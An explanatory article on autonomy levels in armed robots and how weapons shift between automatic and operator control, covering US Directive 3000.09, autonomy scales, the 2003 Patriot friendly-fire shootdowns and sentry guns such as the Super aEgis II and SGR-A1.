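# How armed robots shift between autonomous operation and remote control

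## What autonomy levels are and how a weapon changes level

Armed robots are weapons that do some of the work a soldier or pilot would otherwise do, such as steering, searching for targets, aiming or firing. The term covers armed drones, ground vehicles that carry guns or missiles, and air defence batteries whose computers can launch interceptors. According to Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), drones alone now conduct roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine.

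A weapon's autonomy is how much of its work it does without a person, and this can change after the weapon is built. Some weapons that were built to act alone now serve under an operator who approves every shot. Others began as remotely piloted, meaning that a person at a distance steers and fires them in real time over a control link (a radio, satellite, mobile-network or cable connection), and later gained the ability to finish an attack without that person. Still others began as pre-programmed weapons, which fly by themselves to coordinates set before launch and choose no target, until a refit added a camera and a link. Jamming can also change a weapon's level of autonomy in the middle of a flight. These changes matter to the officials who approve weapons, because troops may use a weapon at a different level from the one tested. They also matter when deciding who answers for a death, because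 that depends partly on who or what picked the target.

### Autonomy belongs to a task

*Autonomous Systems*, a volume NATO published in 2015, defines an autonomous machine as one that can perform a task without human input. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who edited the volume with Williams, adds that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one names the task. A self-driving car, for example, finds its own way, but the passenger still picks the destination.

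Engineers can automate each step of an attack separately. Navigation brings the weapon to the area and keeps it on course. Detection registers that something is there, such as a hot engine or a radar signal. Identification establishes what the object is, for example whether it is a tank or a tractor, and whether it is friend or enemy. Target selection marks that particular object for attack. The weapon then fires or, if it is a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target), dives. Many weapons also have terminal guidance, which automatically steers them onto the target in the last part of the flight. Identification and selection are easy to confuse. Software that labels every tank in a video image has identified tanks, but it has selected one only if the software, rather than an operator, determines which tank to attack.

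Militaries had automated much of this sequence by the time Scharre wrote. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on machines to sense it, help identify it and guide the missile, but the pilot decides whether to engage. An armed ground vehicle could divide the work in the same way. It could plan its route, drive itself to a ridge, find three trucks with its camera, rank them by threat and send the picture to an operator. It would fire only when the operator picked a truck and pressed the trigger. A tank with an active-protection system reverses this division. The crew drive by hand, while the system detects an incoming rocket and shoots at it before they could react.

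A machine that is highly autonomous in one function may have little autonomy in another. Scharre noted in 2015 that hobby drones costing under $1,000 could take off, land and follow a moving object by themselves, and in that respect had more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone that crews flew remotely.

A weapon does not need sophisticated software to be autonomous. A landmine uses a simple mechanical switch, and once someone has armed it, no person decides when it explodes. Gregory Allen explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) that ordinary software can run the autonomous mode of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives on their source. Scharre therefore distinguishes the relation between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine, and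 the task it performs. A weapon can change in any one of these without changing in the other two.

Andrew Williams, Scharre's co-editor, distinguishes between platform and system, which helps explain refits. The *platform* is the part that carries out the mission, such as an aircraft, while the *system* also includes the ground station, the crew and the communications between them. No one sits inside a Predator drone, but a large ground crew runs it, so the system is manned. On this view, a change of autonomy level transfers control from one part of the system to another, for example from people in a ground station to a computer on board. Bondar and Mande extend this reasoning in their CSIS paper. They argue that if battlefield software on a distant server assigns targets to drones, the selection happens on the server, and a definition that covers only the drone leaves that step out.

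### The Pentagon's three categories and the loop

Governments have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Allen notes that the United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on such weapons, and its vocabulary has since spread into public debate. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The definitions below come from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the president ordered the department to update in a June 2026 memorandum.

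An *autonomous weapon system*, once someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets ("select and engage" in the directive) without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a type of autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The classification depends on how a weapon selects and engages targets, not on whether its other functions are autonomous. Allen gives the example of a hypersonic missile that adjusts its own flight path, which gives it autonomy in navigation but does not make it an autonomous weapon system under the directive.

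Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about the "loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an action. In Scharre's account, a person is *in the loop* when the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. A person is *on the loop* when the machine can continue alone but they watch it and can intervene. A person is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene. The two sets of terms correspond roughly as follows.

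| Pentagon category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | An operator | Choose the target; the machine may search, track, rank and home | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous weapon system without supervision | The weapon | Nothing after activation | Out of the loop |

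The loop terms match the Pentagon's categories only loosely. The Pentagon counts a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target, even though the missile needs no help after launch, often cannot be recalled, and so can seem to have no one in the loop. The terms also mislead people about what American policy requires. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Allen corrects him in a CSIS essay, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, which subjects autonomous weapons to extra review but does not ban them.

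The term "specific target group" is one of two weak points in the definitions. The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and says that a general type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. Noah Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, tests this with a scenario. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected. Tan thinks the chain of human judgment has arguably broken, and the directive has no rule for this case. If the chain has broken, the drones have moved from semi-autonomous to autonomous without any change to their software.

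The other weak point is that the two definitions overlap. An autonomous weapon system is one that *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets alone, in an army that forbids it to do so, fits both definitions. Tan avoids the overlap by calling a weapon fully autonomous when it is both able and authorised to act without the operator. That is a sensible reading, but it makes the category depend on orders, which a commander can change quickly. For its approval rules, the department classifies weapons by their operating modes, the settings that determine which functions the machine performs and which need an operator. It treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

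Supervision is also less reliable than the category suggests. By definition, the operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon has failed, and the department lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An operator who supervises by radio therefore stays on the loop only while the radio works. Scharre wrote that at least 30 nations had or were developing supervised weapons against incoming missiles, rockets and shells. He stressed that their controllers sat on the same vehicle or base as the weapon and could override it by hand. The operator of a drone two hundred kilometres away cannot do that if the radio fails.

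### Why a single number does not work

Engineers have long wanted something finer than three categories. The best-known scale has ten steps and usually goes under the names of Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, though Williams reproduces it under Sheridan's name alone. It describes how a person and a computer share a decision:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
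3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person.

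For a weapon, the important step is from level 5, where it fires only if the operator approves, to level 6, where it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator is "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6. From level 7 upward, the operator learns of the shot afterwards or not at all.

Williams grants that scales like this give policymakers a reasonable grasp of the subject and fit easily into regulations, and defence departments adopted them partly to track whether their programmes were progressing. But he objects that they are ambiguous, are not based on measurement and do not refer to any particular function. The numbers are only ranks, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and the distance between two neighbouring levels has no meaning.

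Autonomy scales also disagree, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. A pre-programmed weapon that flies to stored coordinates and explodes is at level 1 on Bruce Clough's scale for uncrewed aircraft, which runs from 0 to 10. A NATO industry group would put it at level 2 of 4. On the US Office of Naval Research's six-level scale, it arguably reaches the top level, because after launch it needs no human intervention to do anything it was designed to do.

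Some engineers tried to fix this by scoring functions separately. Ryan Proud and colleagues, working for NASA, set out eight levels for each of four activities: observing, orienting (making sense of the data), deciding and acting. The armed vehicle on the ridge could then score high for observing but only 3 for acting, where level 3 means that the computer carries out the action after a person approves. Separate scores describe the vehicle more accurately, but eight levels in four activities allow 4,096 profiles, and Williams points out that the result still depends on how one divides up the functions. Some schemes average the scores into one figure, which brings back the original fault because a high score for self-navigation could hide the fact that a person controls every shot.

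In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the department's studies of autonomy levels and recommended that it stop using the levels. The board objected that they focused attention on the computer, when the real design problem was how people and computers work together, and that one system could be at several levels at once. It proposed asking which mental tasks the person does and which the machine does in each phase of a mission. This method is much better for weapons that change level. The term "autonomy level" is still useful if it refers to one function at a time, such as how much of the navigation or target selection the machine does without a person.

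### Two standards without a measure

Knowing who performs each task leaves open whether the person's share is large enough. Two phrases dominate that argument.

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force. Its glossary deliberately leaves the phrase undefined. Tan cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the right level varies with the setting in which the weapon operates. In Just Security, Tan describes the standard as a calculation of risk based on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. It does not require anyone to be in constant control. A commander could exercise appropriate judgment hours before an attack by choosing the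 area, the time limit and the kind of target.

Campaigners and scholars more often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which also has no agreed definition. It usually means that a person understands the situation, has time to think, makes a real decision about the attack and can still call it off. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, urge states to preserve something close to this, "real-time, direct human assessment of, and control over, specific targeting decisions". The requirement to assess specific targets separates this standard from the American one. A weapon that hunts for radars inside a set area, during an hour that a careful commander chose, might pass the American test, but it would fail Bode and Watts's because nobody assesses the particular radar it attacks.

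Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition, which at least 16 states had acquired. They found that manufacturers advertise most of them as having a person in the loop, meaning that the operator authorises the strike, watches through a two-way data link and can abort. They nevertheless conclude that automation appears to have reduced the quality of the operator's judgment, to the point where control may be "more nominal than meaningful". They acknowledge that their evidence is weak, because they worked from open sources, which rarely reveal what an operator saw or how long the decision took. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference from how the weapons work, with little direct observation of operators to support it.

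Neither standard has a measure, so no one can use a scale to determine whether control of a weapon was sufficient. But an investigator can establish who selected the target, what that person could see, how many seconds they had, and whether they could have stopped the attack.

### Design, mode, rules and use

Arguments over whether a weapon is autonomous often go nowhere because the two sides are describing different things, such as what the manufacturer says the weapon can do and what the army's policy allows. It helps to separate the weapon's design (what its engineers built it to do), its mode (the setting its crew have chosen), its rules (what orders and policy allow) and its use (what happened in a given engagement).

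A weapon's autonomy level can depend on whether it is judged by its design, its current mode, the rules for its use, or how it is used in practice. Suppose a gun turret at the gate of a base is designed to detect intruding drones and shoot them down unaided. The crew keep it in a mode that waits for approval, and standing orders allow them to switch to automatic fire only during a mass attack. One night the alarm sounds eleven times in a minute, and the tired operator presses "approve" each time without looking at the screen. The turret is autonomous by design but semi-autonomous in its current mode, and the rules permit either level depending on the circumstances. In practice, it selected all eleven targets without human review.

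A shift in autonomy is a gap between any two of these. Design and rules differ when an army forbids a function that the engineers built in, leaving the weapon with a latent capability. Tan reports that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Rules and mode differ when a crew under attack chooses a setting that its orders prohibit. Mode and use differed in the turret, where the setting required a decision that the operator did not really make. A gap may last for a weapon's whole service life or for the ninety seconds after a jammer comes on. The Department of Defense clearly regards such gaps as a danger, since it instructs commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and approval.

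Each of the four also requires different evidence. Manuals and manufacturers' statements are evidence of design, though Tan observes that contractors will describe a product in whatever terms win the contract. Software logs and crew testimony can establish the mode. The rules appear in published policy or, more often, in secret orders. Use is the hardest to document because it takes recordings, wreckage, witnesses or an official inquiry, and for most attacks none of these is public. A brochure that advertises "full autonomy" therefore proves nothing about any particular strike, and a ministry's assurance that an operator always decides is evidence of little beyond its rules.

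### What moves a weapon from one level to another

Losing the control link causes the most abrupt change in autonomy level. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection, the weapon switches to lost-link behaviour that was programmed in advance. Scharre listed several options for an aircraft, which might return to base, continue surveillance, strike preauthorised fixed targets, hunt for moving targets, or fire back if fired upon. A remotely piloted aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon system if it starts hunting for targets, whereas flying home makes only its navigation autonomous.

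The other causes work more slowly. Soldiers take manual control of tasks that the machine does badly, and automate tasks that a poor radio link keeps interrupting. After an accident, commanders may forbid automatic fire or require a second check. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may shoot, can require an operator's approval even when the weapon can fire without it. Customers may demand an approval step as a condition of buying, or pay to have it removed. Refitting an old weapon with a new camera, modem or guidance computer also changes how tasks are divided between operator and machine, in ways the original designers didn't plan.

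Some of these pressures favour more autonomy and others favour less. Bode and Watts see a long trend towards more autonomy in targeting, and there are clear reasons for one: missiles arrive faster than people can respond, links are easy to jam, and operators are scarce. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind a single small drone hitting a target in Ukraine. But machines fail badly in conditions that their programmers did not foresee, as Scharre warned, and a crew that has lost trust in an automatic function will stop using it. A single refit can even move two functions in opposite directions. If a pre-programmed drone is given a video link and a target-tracking computer, a person can steer it for most of the flight, while over the last few hundred metres, where it used to fly blind to a map reference, it can now pursue a moving vehicle automatically.

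## Patriot air defence: automatic firing and the return of operator control in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its crew can set it to fire automatically or only on an operator's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Commanders tried to return control of firing to people after the first incident, but the second happened ten days later. Several inquiries followed, and an Army psychologist spent years studying the crews, so there is unusually good evidence of what happened when the Army returned the firing decision to human operators.

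### One console, two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at screens. According to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while the tactical control assistant supplies information about each target and fires the missile. A battalion command post oversees the batteries and can give them orders.

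*Patriot Wars* (2017) describes how the computer and the crew divide the work. John Hawley, who wrote it, is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In both semi-automatic and automatic mode, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew add what they know from elsewhere, such as reports of friendly flights, and judge whether the object is hostile and whether their rules allow them to attack it. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight.

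The modes therefore differ at a single step, and that difference changes Patriot from a semi-autonomous weapon system to an operator-supervised autonomous one. Hawley thinks the practical difference is much larger. He describes the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which the crew can influence the computer's reasoning. An operator who doubts how the computer has classified an object can do little except stop the shot.

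One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic firing logic derived from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone had given Safeguard permission to engage, its computer ran the battle. That suited a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and enemy aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Its developers included the automatic mode because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency. Early studies, to which Hawley contributed, suggested that the logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, but the mode remained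 in the system.

Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Crews began using its automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, because such engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit, but the Army was confident after the war and kept using the automatic mode. Meanwhile, it used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but by his account nobody acted on it.

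### The Tornado and the F-16

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted in its review of the war that Patriot had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. About 60 batteries operated beneath some 41,000 coalition flights and engaged nine Iraqi missiles in thirty days. At that ratio, software that mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile would show crews about as many false missiles as real ones.

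The first mistake came at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, as a Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

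British investigators found faults in both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term refers to working apart from headquarters, not to automatic firing.

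The firing mode remains uncertain. The British summary does not state it, but its wording (the crew "launched the missile") suggests that a person acted, whereas the Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and adds that if the crew had waited, the jet's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army fitted the weapon to its operators, gives under ten seconds. The British figure is better supported, since the British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and American witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The difference matters because a crew with under ten seconds, unlike one with a minute,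 has hardly any time to question the display.

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about thirty miles south of Najaf. US Central Command told the Associated Press that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an item on a military news site, reports that the Patriot crew was sheltering from mortar fire and had left the radar and launchers on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console when the radar locked on to the jet. However, StrategyPage gives no source, and the Board's summary does not mention this account.

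### The standby order and the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley writes that they apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until the launchers were made ready, so people again decided whether to fire.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when, near Karbala, a Patriot battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, reconstructs the next few seconds from unnamed Army sources. The display gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery, and the battalion command post saw the same missile. An officer there ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The crew could have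 opened a tab showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two interceptors launched before anyone checked, and one killed White.

In Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure. Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), in which two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed, before the command post ordered the launch.

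The two versions also differ on what the radar detected. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference made the radar show a missile that did not exist, and that the interceptor, searching for it with its own seeker, found the F/A-18. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that two Patriot radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode could generate a "ghost" target, in which case the false missile came from tracking the jet itself. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators may never settle the question.

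Whether the standby order contributed to White's death depends partly on when it took effect. Hawley dates it between the two shootdowns. In his earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he says only that some units adopted the practice after the "fratricides", plural. But Riggs, writing within a year of the event, also describes the launchers as waiting for an order before they could fire, which supports a date between the shootdowns, at least for this battalion.

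A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would have fired without the order, perhaps sooner, so the order did not create the danger. Its flaw was making one command serve two purposes. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have prepared the launchers and left the crew to authorise the shot, but with the computer on automatic it also gave permission to fire. Giving a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another is called mode confusion. If Central Command is right, the director was not confused and made the wrong decision after his second look because all the displays in front of him showed the same thing.

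The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval could. The units fired no more missiles in the campaign and, luckily, faced no more ballistic missiles.

### Why the crews believed the screen

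Central Command found no negligence by those who shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it disciplined nobody over either aircraft. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the F/A-18 inquiry did find that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not explain how. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because it judged him in hindsight for doing what the Army had trained him to do. His objection gains some force because a missile in flight leaves a supervisor very little time, and supervisors need time to notice that a machine is failing and work out what to do, as Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

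The inquiries criticised the organisation more heavily. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". It also concluded that the crews' trust in the software was much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army board went further. In classified reports that Hawley quotes, it criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and training built on "rote drills", and called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

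In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They concluded that developers had automated some functions without asking whether people could perform the rest. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that operator training never covered this. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

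The team called the result automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to stop checking it and accept what it recommends. This explains much of what happened, but Riggs shows that some crews had learned to be suspicious. In Kuwait before the invasion, he watched false missiles appear on the screens, and once saw a contractor's employee burst into the command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. When White's aircraft appeared weeks later, it did not look like any of the false missiles they had seen, and the crew seem to have believed the display even though they doubted the system in general.

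Automation can also prevent people from acquiring the skill they need to correct it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains that operators of manual weapons start with easy cases and work up to hard ones, whereas an automatic system may handle the easy cases itself. Software that filters information can also hide the patterns that teach beginners to recognise an odd target. Experienced operators lose skill too, because they practise less. Reliability makes this worse, because operators check a system less carefully the longer it goes without an error.

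The team compared the time that different organisations took to prepare people for such work.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28 to 40 months |

According to research that Hawley and colleagues cite, entry-level expertise takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. They do not say that Israeli training was the right length, or compare American and Israeli friendly-fire records. The figures show that American crews had little preparation, but not how many mistakes a longer course would have prevented.

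### Whether handing back control restores judgment

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in. If he is right, requiring human approval achieves little when the operator has never practised rejecting the machine's recommendations. That would weaken Scharre's argument that semi-autonomous weapons have a natural fail-safe in the operator who must authorise every shot.

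The best evidence for Hawley's claim comes from a later trial. The Army rewrote Patriot's software and added a coordination centre at battalion level, after accepting that two people in a van could no longer manage the job alone. A unit trained on the new arrangement until the summer of 2006. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that produce them were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test. But the trial was a poor way to isolate the effect of practice, because the unit's training had gone badly, the equipment lost track of aircraft and dropped network connections, and no well-practised crew took the same test for comparison.

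Two incidents that Riggs reports from unnamed sources suggest that crews could overrule Patriot despite the Army training failures Hawley describes. About a hundred miles south of White's aircraft, another battery's screen began showing the F/A-18 flying with him as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they studied the flight data and held fire. The next day, the screen of the battery that had killed White showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its battalion and had authority to shoot, but its commanders did nothing because they no longer trusted the system.

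The first of these crews was farther from the front and had time to examine the evidence. The second had stopped believing its screen and might also have ignored a real missile. Hawley and colleagues warn against both blind faith in the software and wholesale mistrust of it, and want crews to learn when it is reliable. Hawley's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Returning the decision to a person helps only if that person also has time, information and practice. More practice might have led the crew that fired on the Tornado to wait, but it would not have repaired the aircraft's IFF or given the crew a proper link to headquarters.

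His team built a demonstration course around closely supervised practice, and it went well. Units gained access to more training equipment afterwards, but *Not by widgets alone* records little progress on changing the teaching itself, which the team thought was the most important change.

### The case for automatic fire

Hawley would keep the automatic mode. Many ballistic missiles arriving together could overwhelm operators who must approve each shot, and people who trust the machine too little can restrict it when it should act on its own. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control but also accepted that defence against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design.

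Patriot performed well against missiles in Iraq. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that it engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed all nine. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success, and confirms that none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. These results are stronger evidence for the weapon than for automatic firing. Nine missiles in a month were far fewer than in a massed attack, and the results do not show how many a crew could have stopped while approving each shot.

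A rule that allows automatic fire against ballistic missiles but requires approval for everything else depends on correct classification. The batteries near Karbala were already in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles when they fired, but this did not protect White because the system had misclassified his aircraft, or a ghost of it. Classification remains difficult. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 after identifying it as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to the investigation described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

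The Army eventually replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the battery engages a target. *Not by widgets alone* describes the setting as having the same effect as standby "without the downside". Preparing a launcher no longer counts as permission to fire, so the word "ready" is no longer ambiguous. Hawley reported that, as of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve any Patriot shot, and trainees were studying incidents like those of 2003 to learn to question the computer's classifications. However, their courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still left the control van for other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistake when they met situations outside the script.

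## Weapons that can fire alone but are fielded with an operator

The US Army returned control of Patriot's firing to operators only after the system had killed three airmen. Prospective buyers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that could find and shoot people by itself, asked for an operator because they feared it would make a mistake. After building a radar-hunting drone, an Israeli manufacturer made a model with a camera and a radio link so that a person could choose the target. An American company says that operators must approve attacks its drones could carry out alone. Each of these weapons has, or may have, an autonomous function that its users reportedly leave off. Outsiders find it hard to check whether the function is off, as a dispute over a Turkish drone in Libya showed.

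### Sentry guns with an approval step

DoDAAM, a company in Daejeon, South Korea, unveiled the Super aEgis II in 2010. The turret carries a heavy machine gun, and its cameras can reportedly detect a person three kilometres away by day and just over two at night. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the turret's designers meant it to complete every step of an attack alone. It could also question and warn an intruder through a speech interface.

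Jungsuk Park, a senior research engineer at DoDAAM, told the BBC that the original version of the company's gun turret had an "auto-firing system", but that all its customers wanted safeguards. They worried that the gun "might make a mistake", according to a repost of the article, everthing24's *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016). DoDAAM found the safeguards technically easy to add and gave the turret three operating modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire, which makes the turret a semi-autonomous weapon system. In the second, the turret acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

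DoDAAM said that every customer had chosen the first mode. The company has reportedly exported the turret to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and other important sites. SIPRI's account of the safeguards and the customers' choice relies on the same BBC article, so both claims come from the manufacturer. The redesign is credible because DoDAAM had little reason to invent a story in which its customers distrusted its product. Its statement about the customers' settings is weaker evidence, because a manufacturer does not necessarily know how a foreign army uses a gun after delivery.

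The redesign kept automatic firing. Army Guide's catalogue entry *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" as a feature. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DoDAAM and the South Korean military tested the autonomous mode extensively, and that customers can have most of the safety features changed so that the software detects a person and fires. People have strayed into the prohibited zones around exported turrets a few times, but StrategyPage found it unclear whether a turret in automatic mode had ever shot anyone.

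The sentry guns that SIPRI examined recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. The Super aEgis II can reportedly sense explosives under a person's clothes, and DoDAAM was working on software to recognise uniforms, but neither would help the gun recognise an unarmed farmer at dusk as a civilian. Some commentators conclude that using such a gun in fully autonomous mode would always be unlawful. Others think it could be lawful where commanders can reasonably expect no civilians and the circumstances make force proportionate, as in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

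Samsung completed an older sentry gun, the SGR-A1, in 2006, and experts still disagree about whether it could fire by itself. SIPRI reports that it could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Human Rights Watch (2012) likewise wrote that the gun could fire if a human gave the command.

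An essay on Lawfare, a site about national security law, collects evidence that the Samsung gun has an automatic mode. It cites a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, which states that the gun has an autonomous function, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who agrees. The essay also infers this from a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team. He told an engineering institute that a person rather than the robot should make the ultimate decision about shooting. This is weaker evidence, because an engineer might equally say "should" to explain why the team had left the function out.

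Even so, *The South Korean Sentry*, an excerpt from the essay published by Stanford CIS, concludes that nobody can be sure whether the sentry has an autonomous function. It says Samsung and the South Korean government could not have admitted to one, partly because they had already received bad press about killer robots on the border. If that is right, their denials prove little, but this does not make the function more likely to exist.

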